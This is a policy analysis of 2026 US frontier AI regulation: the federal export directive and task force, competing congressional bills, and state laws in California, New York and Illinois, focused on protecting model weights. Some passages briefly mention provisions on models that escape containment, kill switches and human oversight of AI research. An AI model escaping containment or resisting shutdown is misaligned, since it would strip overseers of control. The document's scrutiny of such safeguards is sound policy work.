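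The voluntary framework from the June order has not made the process much clearer. Officials discussed a draft with Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and others on August 4, but the White House did not plan to publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology, according to *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Smaller AI companies also disliked the secrecy, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026). Their complaint is practical, because they cannot plan releases around rules they do not know.

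The NSA may have more influence than any published document suggests. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the agency examines unreleased models closely and occasionally slows them down, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". It does not name the models or explain what "rejected" meant. An official may have told a company that its model was too dangerous, and the company may have chosen to wait, which would involve no legal power. But if the official threatened an export letter, the company faced something close to a licensing system, based on an untested reading of the law.

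### The Super Intelligence Force

In October, Trump moved part of this work into the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who oversees the NSA. It adopted its charter on October 15 and has 120 days, until about mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle rapid AI development. Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the task force had commissioned a study of risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity, and the control of models. The task force also told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", as quoted by Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

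No reported statute lets the Force give companies orders or fine them, though the warning sounds like a regulator's. Its main instrument so far is an accord that Trump signed on September 29 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

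The accord had no deadlines until a meeting on December 3. Each company then agreed that by December 31 it would set up an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each company should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, reports that there is no penalty for missing a date.

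The deadline comes a year before Illinois's audit requirement begins, so companies may have auditors before state law requires them. But the published federal commitments include none of Illinois's rules on the audit's scope, the auditor's independence or publication, and they do not mention model weights. A company could still include weight security in its "technical safety controls", and an auditor who considered stolen weights a safety problem might insist on it.

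The Force might gain some leverage indirectly. Andrew Ferguson, one of its vice chairs, also leads the Federal Trade Commission. The commission could treat a false announcement about these standards as deception, much as it does when a company breaks its own privacy policy.

### The NSA and cryptography research

The latest dispute is over what companies may learn from their own models. While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that they had promptly told the government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They described no immediate threat to the public, and the weaknesses do not affect the newer encryption standards that NIST designed to withstand quantum computers.

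*The New York Times* had reported two days earlier that the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. As of December 4, neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed this (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). VandeHei also reported that the administration had requested a pause, but could not establish whether every company had complied. On December 8, the NSA disputed the reports and denied that it was slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). No one has identified a law that would have let the agency order a pause.

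Whatever the NSA asked for, VandeHei reports that one of the officials' fears was that China might steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption. That would be a theft of what Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call insights, not of weights. The companies responded by limiting access to the findings. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they will also keep their methods unpublished. These precautions are sensible, but the companies chose them and check them themselves.

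### Which measures protect the weights?

| Measure | What it mainly governs | Legal force on developers |
|---|---|---|
| AI Action Plan | Protection of weights, among many other goals | None |
| Advanced AI Security Readiness Act | Protection of weights | None; it would produce advice |
| Defense purchasing requirements | Protection of AI that the department buys | Through contracts |
| CAISI agreements | Knowledge of capabilities | Voluntary |
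| June 2026 order | Knowledge of capabilities and early access | Voluntary |
| Export directive | Access to models | Binding until June 30, 2026 |
| September accord | Companies' own safety controls | Voluntary |
| Reported cryptography request | Knowledge of dangerous findings | None identified |

Since Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order, no published federal measure has required developers in general to tell the government how they protect their model weights. The only measure that bound a developer without its consent did not address the theft of weights.

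Restricting access to a model protects the public only as long as the developer keeps control of it. The foreign intelligence services that Commerce cited in June would have little need for an account if they could copy Mythos 5. Someone could still defend the administration's priorities on the grounds that access may be the more urgent problem, since anyone with an account can try to misuse a released model, while stealing weights takes skill and money.

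### Speed, secrecy and accountability

Executive action has the advantage of speed. The Commerce Department cut off foreign users' access to Fable 5 within hours, while New York and Illinois gave developers months to prepare for their laws. If a model gave strangers the means to attack a power grid, it would be unreasonable to wait for a legislature to act.

Secrecy also has uses. The companies and the government kept the encryption weaknesses quiet for months while they prepared a public warning, and earlier publicity could have helped attackers more than defenders. A classified test of models' hacking ability is reasonable too, since publishing it would give attackers ideas and let developers train their models to pass.

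Because of the June directive, Anthropic lost a product that by its own count had hundreds of millions of users, and the letter it received did not explain the problem. If the company is right that weaker models could do the same things, a short technical exchange beforehand would have prevented most of the damage. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block dangerous releases, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

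RUSI contrasts the American approach with the EU's AI Act, which gives European officials published powers to demand information and evaluate models. Officials can still act quickly under published powers. Congress could let an agency suspend a release immediately, provided that the agency gave the developer written reasons within days and a judge could review them in private. The test itself could stay classified, but there is little reason to hide the rules about who must submit a model, how long a review takes and how to appeal, because they would give attackers nothing useful.

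Informal arrangements also leave Congress and the public unable to judge the results. Outsiders can at least read and criticize California's clause on weights, but the published record doesn't show whether the NSA is pressing companies hard on the same subject in private or hasn't raised it at all.

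## What would the bills before Congress require, and would they override state law?

Members of Congress have proposed several statutes that could replace the informal arrangements of 2026, but none had become law by early December. Under the main proposals from June to October, developers would accept federal duties and outside checks in exchange for states losing the power to impose their own. The three leading texts in December would add federal duties without taking that power away.

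The table compares six texts. The last three entries come mainly from Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer. The entry on Anthropic's draft comes from an earlier Transformer article. A dash marks a point that these articles do not cover.

| Proposal | What developers would disclose | What security they would owe | Who would check | What would happen to state law |
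|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Great American AI Act** (June draft) | Framework, release reports, incidents within 15 days | They describe how they secure weights and follow the description | Licensed auditors | No state rules on model development for three years |
| **FRONTIER Act** (July) | Framework, release reports, incidents within 72 hours | The same, plus any minimum that the Commerce Department sets | Auditors, and licensed verifiers for the largest developers | No state rules on disclosure, audits or incident reports |
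| **Anthropic's draft** (October) | — | Provisions on security protocols | Evaluators who certify themselves | No state laws on frontier AI |
| **FRONTIER Act** (Trahan's revision) | — | No binding federal safety standards | Independent verifiers | Stronger state laws survive |
| **MONITOR Act** (December) | — | — | Independent verifiers, with federal approval before release | Stronger state laws survive |
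| **SAFE AI Act** (December draft) | Framework and incident reports | Federal safety standards, which might cover weights | Government evaluators inside companies | Stronger state laws survive |

### The June draft

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on June 4 as a 269-page discussion draft. Two more members from each party joined them. The draft's rules for frontier models resemble those in SB 53. A company with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish and follow a framework that covers the cybersecurity of its model weights, among other things. Fines could reach $1 million a day, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte.

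The draft's audit rules go further than those in the state laws. CAISI would license "independent verification organizations" to check whether a developer followed its framework and whether the framework was good enough, and they could fail a developer on either count. Illinois's auditors will check only whether a developer followed its framework.

The draft would also change what counts as an incident. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the draft's definition does not require anyone to have suffered harm. This would remove the harm requirement that lets developers leave most thefts of model weights unreported under state law.

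But the draft sets no required level of security. The only provision on model weights in its cybersecurity title is a request for the Government Accountability Office (GAO) to report on how developers protect them and whether that protection is sufficient. The report would be useful because little public evidence exists, but no developer would have to act on it.

In return, states could not enforce any law "specifically targeting the development of AI models" for three years. General laws, common-law claims and rules on how people use AI would survive. Trahan's office said that the California, New York and Illinois laws would be "federalized", but Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) found that the bill does not distinguish this from preemption. The ban would probably also cover any future state rule on protecting model weights, at least while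 a model was in training. States would then give up the chance to set a security standard and get a GAO report instead.

### Why the trade drew fire from both sides

On paper, the trade would give developers one set of rules and people worried about catastrophic risk a nationwide audit requirement. Only Illinois now requires audits. State attorneys general could still seek injunctions under the federal rules. Trahan's office argued that such standards "belong and can be better implemented at the federal level".

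Safety groups objected mainly to the preemption. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called it a "generational mistake" that would turn a floor on state legislation into a federal ceiling. His group was already running ads in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the attention to catastrophic risk but said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

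Some in the industry objected to the auditing requirements. Patrick Hedger of the trade group NetChoice said the "aggressive auditing regime" could put trade secrets at risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The White House was also skeptical and had resisted any approach that put strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Many observers expected the draft to die in committee, according to *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff.

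Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, thought that the draft was the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far but that its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good. That seems right, particularly on security, because the ban on state rules was much wider than the federal duties that would replace them. Hedger's worry about trade secrets is easier to address. Illinois already lets developers require auditors to read sensitive documents on the developer's premises and leave without copies, and Congress could allow the same.

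### What the FRONTIER Act would require on weights

Seven weeks later, the sponsors turned the core of the draft into a bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). Obernolte introduced it on July 23 with five cosponsors, including Trahan. The bill is meant to replace a patchwork of state rules with uniform national standards, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

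The bill has three tiers, based on what a company earned and spent over the previous three years. Any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report at release and report critical safety incidents. Such a company must also publish a framework and hire an auditor every year if it has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development. If it has more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, it must also hire a licensed verifier. The middle tier would cover well-funded start-ups with few customers, which the state laws' $500 million revenue test leaves out. The Commerce Department could raise these thresholds but not lower them, so a small but dangerous model would stay outside the law, which was Newsom's complaint about SB 1047.

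The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) has a clause on model weights much like California's. It would require a developer's framework to describe how the developer carries out "cybersecurity to secure nonpublic model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer". "Nonpublic" avoids the ambiguity of California's "unreleased" because it plainly covers the weights of a released model that stay on the developer's servers.

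Several other provisions matter more for security than this clause:

- Any unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights is a reportable incident, whether or not anyone is hurt, and the developer has 72 hours to report it.
- A developer that redacts its framework must send Commerce the full text.
- A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security must set "minimum requirements" for frameworks within 180 days, covering every topic a framework has to address, including the security of weights.

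The last of these could become a security rule. If the Under Secretary accepted only frameworks that committed the developer to SL3, every large developer would have to reach SL3, because developers must implement and comply with their frameworks. The bill may not allow this. A developer would argue that minimum requirements for a framework concern what the document covers, such as which attackers the company has considered. The bill's wording favors the broader reading, because it defines a framework as a set of "technical and organizational protocols" rather than a description of them. But a court would probably have to decide, and an Under Secretary who preferred light rules could require only a longer description.

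The licensed verifiers could also press a company with weak defenses to improve them. At least every six months, a verifier would judge whether the company's precautions were adequate, based on whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, including the risk from how the developer stores it. This is a loose test for security because a company with a very useful model could argue that the benefits justify weaker protection, even though better protection would barely reduce those benefits. If the verifier recommends changes, the company must answer within 14 days, but the bill does not plainly require it to make them.

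In the earlier hypothetical theft, a company with $600 million in annual revenue would not have to report the theft to any state. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours, and each day of delay after that could cost it $1 million. Any state attorney general who had signed up would also receive the report and could sue. The company is too small for a licensed verifier, though, so its auditor would only check whether its defenses match what the company promised.

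### Emergency orders

The secretary of commerce could also suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would require written reasons and last 90 days, and it could be renewed. The company could get a hearing within 30 days of requesting it and could challenge a final order in federal court. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and a person who deliberately broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

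An order may depend on "specified safeguards or security measures", so the secretary could forbid a company to use a model internally until it had moved the weights to an isolated network. This is the bill's most direct power over security. But it applies only in emergencies, and poor protection of weights may not look like an emergency until someone has stolen them.

The procedure addresses much of the criticism of the June export directive, which gave Anthropic no details of the government's concern. The bill would also make emergency orders the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Commerce could still use export controls for another reason, and a company would have to show that the reason was a pretext.

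### What the FRONTIER Act would leave to the states

The July bill would bar states from regulating disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. Those three subjects cover most of the California, New York and Illinois statutes. The ban has no expiry date, unlike the one in the June draft. General laws that do not target AI developers would still apply, so California could keep using its Unfair Competition Law against OpenAI. Whistleblower protections would probably still apply too, since they are not among the three subjects.

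As written, the bill would probably let California require developers to protect model weights to SL3, even though the state could no longer make them describe their security. This may be an accident of drafting. California would have little means of learning whether developers met the standard, because the bill would stop it from sending outside inspectors, requiring an audit or demanding a report of a theft.

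The timing also favors developers. The bill sets no later date for preemption, so the ban on state rules would take effect when the president signed it, while developers would have up to a year to publish their federal frameworks. The duty to hire a licensed verifier would begin a year after Commerce licensed one with room for clients, and would never begin if Commerce didn't license one. That is a realistic concern, since Commerce's list of "onerous" state laws is already overdue. Until the federal deadline, a developer might argue that neither state nor federal law required it to publish a framework. A state could answer that the bill bars only "new substantive obligations" and that SB 53 is not new, but it is unclear whether "new" means later than the federal law or additional to it.

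Even so, the July bill is a better trade than its critics sometimes allow. Its duties on thefts, redactions and smaller developers are stricter than those of any of the three states. In exchange, it would mostly restrict what states might do later, and Congress could ease that restriction by delaying preemption until the federal duties were in force.

Some advocates accepted the trade. In a statement on Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of the organization Fathom welcomed "a competitive market of independent verifiers" as a way to keep up with technology that changes faster than any law. Competition can also lower standards, because clients choose which verifier to hire. To guard against this, the bill would let the Commerce Department revoke the license of a verifier that misses a failure.

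### Anthropic's leaked draft

In mid-September, Senate negotiators were still working on a similar trade. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block models, and override state AI laws.

A month later, *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The outside evaluators assessing each developer would need no license and could certify themselves. The Commerce Department could never set standards for the evaluators or for what makes a model safe. To block a model, the department would have to persuade a federal court. The court would give no deference to the department's view and would have to consider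 the harm that blocking the model might do to the developer, its users and the public.

The draft would have preempted all three state frontier laws. It would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Nathan Calvin of Encode thought this would probably make it harder to get a court order against a dangerous model. Bullock predicted that self-certified auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits.

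Anthropic's proposal would require the government to prove its case to a judge before acting, so the public would have to wait for the court even when the danger is urgent. Anthropic had reasons for wanting this after the June export directive, but the FRONTIER Act already provides written reasons, a quick hearing and judicial review, while letting the government act first in urgent cases.

Hashim disliked most of the draft but wrote that it had good provisions on companies' security protocols and on models that escape containment. Those provisions fit the framework Anthropic published in June, which asked for a duty to protect model weights. Anthropic therefore seems to have wanted both stronger security rules and weaker regulators. After the criticism, its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that the preemption language was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise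 it.

### The bills of December

By early December, all three leading proposals preserved stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". Each proposal would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive, relying on independent verifiers and setting no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on December 3. It would require companies to get federal approval, based on the work of independent verifiers, before releasing an advanced model. Schiff had already argued in September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), that legislation was needed to make every AI company allow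 outside monitors inside. Like any duty that begins at release, approval would come late for preventing theft, because a model can be stolen before then.

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act, from Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy, the strongest of the three bills. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. Models would have to meet federal safety standards. CAISI could limit how fast a company's models gain new capabilities and could require human oversight of AI research. Developers would be liable when their models took unintended actions against other people.

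It is unclear how much these measures would protect model weights, and Hashim and colleagues do not discuss the subject. Evaluators working inside a company would probably notice poor security, and the federal standards could include security requirements, but a standard about what models do would not necessarily cover how to guard them. The liability rule may not help much either, because a thief who uses a stolen model for an attack intends what the model does.

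The change on state law probably has several causes. The summer's incidents made it harder to argue that states should stand aside, the midterm elections strengthened the Democrats, and some Republicans want their own states to keep a role. Maloy said that the SAFE AI Act "leaves room for Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own", according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Jacobs called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling".

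A federal floor gives developers less reason to support a bill, because they would have to follow federal rules as well as those of California, New York and Illinois, the patchwork they wanted Congress to remove. The state laws' clauses on equivalent federal rules reduce this burden slightly. Illinois's clause is the broadest, but it requires equivalent third-party audits. The independent verifiers in the MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act might meet that condition, but the SAFE AI Act's government evaluators are less likely to.

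### What stands in the way

Most of these proposals are at an early stage. The June draft was only a discussion text, and Anthropic's draft would need a member of Congress to introduce it. The July FRONTIER Act got furthest formally, with sponsors from both parties. The House Energy and Commerce Committee has primary jurisdiction over its subject. Obernolte and Trahan both sit on one of the committee's subcommittees, but neither had a leadership role on the full committee, as IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* noted. In mid-September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor.

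Any bill that has not passed will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Democrats will then control both houses and can choose which bills get hearings and votes. That should help Schiff, Beyer, Jacobs and Trahan, but it will not by itself give them the 60 votes that most bills need in the Senate.

Republican support is therefore important, but so far only the SAFE AI Act has any, from a single backer. Obernolte has not joined the revised FRONTIER Act, though Trahan says they are still talking. He could probably bring more Republicans with him if she restored some preemption, but she might then lose the safety groups that opposed it in June.

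Narrower bills might attract more support. In July, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). This is a duty to act rather than to disclose, but the switch, like the one in SB 1047, would not work on a stolen copy. In September, Senator John Kennedy planned his own kill switch bill, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill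 switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on any of the Senate bills.

Trump would also have to sign any bill, unless two-thirds of both houses voted to override a veto. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act's approval requirement would in effect formalize what the administration already does, so the White House could accept the bill more easily than its strictness suggests. But the administration has so far preferred powers it can use informally, and a statute would bind it as well as the companies.

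The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, and Beyer says its sponsors are seeking comments from experts and working with the relevant committees. If it became law, the secretary of commerce could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would not take effect for 18 months. If Trump signed the bill in July 2027, those measures would begin in January 2029, the month his term ends. By then, Illinois's audits would have been running for a year, and they could continue because the bill would leave stronger state laws in place.

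## How has federal resistance changed what states enact?

The federal government has not overridden any state frontier AI law, but it may have weakened these laws if legislators wrote milder bills to avoid a lawsuit or the loss of a grant. That might explain why the states ask developers to describe their security but don't require a particular level of security. The timing of events supports this explanation weakly in California, somewhat in New York and strongly in several Republican states. In those Republican states, White House officials were fighting disclosure bills, so their success left the states with no frontier law.

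| Date | In Washington | In the states |
|---|---|---|
| **September 2024** | No White House campaign against state AI laws | California's governor vetoes SB 1047 |
| **June 2025** | Congress debates a ten-year moratorium | New York's legislature passes the original RAISE Act |
| **July 2025** | The Senate removes the moratorium, 99 to 1 | California legislators add outside audits to SB 53 |
| **September 2025** | No ban in force | California enacts SB 53 without the audits |
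| **December 2025** | Trump announces his executive order, then signs it on December 11 | New York's governor proposes California's text, then signs a somewhat stricter compromise |
| **February to April 2026** | White House officials contact Republican legislators | Utah shelves a frontier bill; Nebraska and Tennessee narrow theirs to chatbots |
| **May to July 2026** | Commerce's list of "onerous" laws is overdue | Illinois enacts mandatory audits |

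### California's retreat from binding duties

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 while Joe Biden was president, so the Trump administration's hostility cannot explain why California first turned away from binding duties.

The moratorium proposed in 2025 was a serious threat, but it gave state legislators little reason to write milder laws because it would have suspended mild and strict laws alike. New York's legislature passed the original RAISE Act while Congress was still debating the moratorium. That version included a ban on dangerous releases and a requirement for reasonable cybersecurity.

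California's legislators added audits to SB 53 in the month the moratorium failed, then removed them before the final vote. CSIS links their removal to industry opposition, and removing them would not have protected SB 53 from another moratorium. Legislators did still have some reason to worry about federal preemption. Politico's *Trump and Big Tech lose in the latest jockeying over AI regulation* quotes state senator Jerry McNerney as saying, after the U.S. Senate vote on the moratorium, that preemption was still "hanging over our heads".

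Trump's December order gave states a stronger reason to keep their AI laws mild. Levy (2026) reported in *Just months after Trump warned states not to regulate AI* that the order targeted laws that were more than "minimally burdensome". A mild law might therefore avoid a lawsuit that a strict one would attract. New York was the first large state to face the choice between them.

### New York's rewrite

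Governor Hochul proposed her rewrite of the RAISE Act just before Trump signed the order. On the day he signed it, Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported that her proposal that week replaced the bill's text with language nearly identical to SB 53. Lapowsky's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* reports that Trump had already announced the order, so Hochul could have been anticipating it.

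After Trump signed the order, New York's bill became stricter than Hochul had proposed. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) lists what legislators won back by December 19. They restored the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, required more detailed safety plans and created the new oversight office, but did not recover the ban on dangerous releases. A governor who was mainly afraid of the order would probably have refused these additions or vetoed the bill. Hochul instead told the public that she, unlike the federal government, cared about protecting them from AI. Defying Trump had some appeal for a Democratic governor facing re-election.

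Pressure from companies better explains Hochul's first proposal. A lobbying group backed by Andreessen Horowitz had spent more than $300,000 in New York that year opposing AI regulation. In the week of Hochul's proposal, a super PAC called Leading the Future released an advertisement attacking Alex Bores, the bill's Assembly sponsor. The group is funded by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and as a super PAC it can spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. One person who had read the proposal told Lapowsky, "My gut reaction is that the super PAC scared her." Hochul's spokesperson replied that donations have no effect on her decisions, and Bores had recently held a fundraiser that brought her campaign $250,000.

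Lobbying may not fully explain Hochul's changes, which Lapowsky's sources said went beyond what Tech:NYC, the local industry group, had sought. The group had preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to California's, but it also saw an advantage in copying California. Its president, Julie Samuels, said that if New York matched California, "we've just created a national standard", according to City & State's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025).

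New York lost its requirement for reasonable cybersecurity protections, probably because Hochul replaced the whole text with language copied from California's, which had no such requirement. The accounts of the negotiations in City & State and by Lapowsky discuss the release ban, the revenue test and incident reports, but not the cybersecurity requirement, so there may have been no separate fight over it.

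Federal threats could still have helped the lobbyists. Dayen argued in *The American Prospect* that technology companies were playing the federal and state governments against each other, and that Hochul's rewrite might make preemption unnecessary. A company can tell a governor that copying a law already in force in California is safer than defending a stricter one. That argument would have been more persuasive in the week Trump promised his order, though it is hard to tell how much it mattered to Hochul.

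### Pressure on Republican states

The White House had much more success with Republican legislators. In Utah, state representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican who once worked for Google, proposed HB 286, which would have required frontier developers to publish safety and child-protection plans, protected employees who reported dangers, and capped penalties at $1 million. The bill passed its committee unanimously, according to PYMNTS.

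White House officials then spent about two weeks urging Fiefia to drop the bill. According to a source in Axios' *White House pressures Utah lawmaker to kill AI transparency bill* (2026), the officials had offered no changes that would make it acceptable. On February 12, 2026, they sent Utah's Senate majority leader a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), calling the bill "unfixable" and contrary to the administration's AI agenda. They gave no reason.

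Days later, the Utah House set the bill aside, and it never received a final vote. The speaker, Mike Schultz, said he understood the administration's concerns and that lawmakers would keep studying the subject, according to Utah Public Radio's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026). Companies had also opposed the bill, so the White House's opposition may not be the only reason it stalled. But the bill had passed committee unanimously and stopped suddenly after the memo, which is strong evidence that the pressure mattered.

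Tennessee state senator Ken Yager's bill originally resembled the California and New York laws. In April he told a committee that it "was amended at the suggestion of the White House" after a phone call that morning. The amended bill would cover only chatbots and would not regulate a company just for developing frontier models. Axios' *White House leans on GOP states over AI rules* (2026) reported that administration officials had also pressed Nebraska legislators, who narrowed their bill in the same way.

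This pressure worked more through party loyalty than through law, since Utah's legislators knew that the president's staff opposed them. But in March, more than 50 Republican state legislators from 22 states asked Trump to ease the pressure on Utah and other states, according to Mintz's *White House Announces Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026).

Federal resistance kept these states from passing even disclosure rules, the milder kind of law. It did not push them from security rules toward disclosure, because all three bills followed the disclosure model. As a result, only states with Democratic governors have frontier laws, which makes it easier for opponents to describe the laws as partisan.

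### Illinois and the bills still pending

Illinois is the best evidence that federal threats don't keep all state laws mild. In May 2026 its legislature passed SB 315, which includes the audit requirement that California and New York had dropped. The vote was 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House. When asked about Trump's threat, the Senate sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, said Illinois was "pretty independent."

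She had some reason to be relaxed, since Levy reported in mid-June that the White House had given no sign of suing a state over its AI law or withholding money. Governor Pritzker treated federal inaction as a reason to legislate. At the signing, he complained that Congress and the president should have been passing similar laws but were unwilling (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

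The companies' position had also changed. Audit requirements failed in California and New York amid industry opposition but survived in Illinois, where OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill. Company support fits these outcomes better than White House pressure does, because the White House opposed strict state regulation throughout. However, three states are a small sample, and OpenAI may have endorsed a bill it expected to pass anyway. Industry support was not unanimous, and TechNet, a technology trade group, objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards.

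Two other frontier bills have made less progress. Michigan's H.B. 4668 would require outside audits, while Massachusetts's S. 2630 would require developers only to disclose whether they used outside evaluators. In June 2026, CSIS described both as in earlier stages of discussion and Michigan's as far from final approval. No report since then indicates that either has passed.

The slow progress of the bills in Michigan and Massachusetts is weak evidence of federal influence because most AI bills fail. *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden 2026), a memo from the Institute for Family Studies, cites a count of 1,136 AI-related bills in state legislatures in 2025, of which 136 became law. Attributing the delay in either state to federal resistance would require evidence like Yager's statement in Tennessee.

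### Other reasons for modest laws

Governors had their own reasons for caution. Newsom, Hochul and Colorado's Jared Polis each sought or obtained a weaker AI law than their legislature had passed. All three are Democrats who owed Trump no loyalty, but each had an industry to attract or keep. Hochul has since changed her position and talked about requiring a "kill switch", a stronger measure than anything in the bill she rewrote.

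The wish for uniform duties explains why states copied one another, but not why they copied a mild text. If Newsom had signed SB 1047, other states could have copied its duty to protect models instead. Illinois also added audits despite the wish for uniformity.

A more specific explanation for the missing security rules is that states lack expertise. Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told Illinois senators that the federal government was well placed to lead on frontier safety because it had "the resources, expertise and institutions". A lack of expertise helps explain why no state has required SL4, but not why none has a basic security duty, since New York's legislature had already passed one in the original RAISE Act.

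### How three laws can serve as a national standard

A company that offers its model in California, New York and Illinois is likely to fall under all three states' laws, wherever it is based. Because the core duties match, Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) advises developers to run one compliance program for all three states and plan for the shortest reporting deadline. A developer that does this has no reason to write a separate, weaker framework for Ohio, so people there in effect get the same published information without a state law.

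The three states have about 20 percent of the country's population, as Dougherty notes, but about 40 percent of the US AI market by the lawmakers' rough estimate. Even a much smaller share would make leaving them expensive for a developer. OpenAI chose to adapt, and on the day the Illinois House passed SB 315 it released a Frontier Governance Framework designed to match all three states' requirements, according to Crowell.

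The 40 percent figure makes the number of states seem more important for disclosure than it is. Anyone can read a framework that California requires a company to publish. Lapowsky therefore considered a copy of SB 53 in New York largely redundant, except that it would give a second attorney general the power to punish violations. That power is useful because one office may lack the staff or the will to bring a case. The later laws also add to the standard where they are stricter. For example, Illinois's audit summaries will be public, so residents of other states can use them too.

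Companies and legislators disagree about whether this standard should be a minimum or a maximum. Bores said the final RAISE Act proved that SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety", and Illinois's audits support his claim. But New York and Illinois also copied the weakest part of California's law, a clause on model weights that sets no required level of security.

A security rule could also have national effects. If California made a company guard its weights to SL3, people everywhere would be safer from the theft of those weights. But California would have to do most of the work. It would need inspectors with technical skills and a secure place to keep what they found. If the weights were in a Texas data center, California would have to make its inspectors' access to the building a condition of doing business in the state. Other states would benefit without paying for enforcement, so each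 would have a reason to wait for someone else to act.

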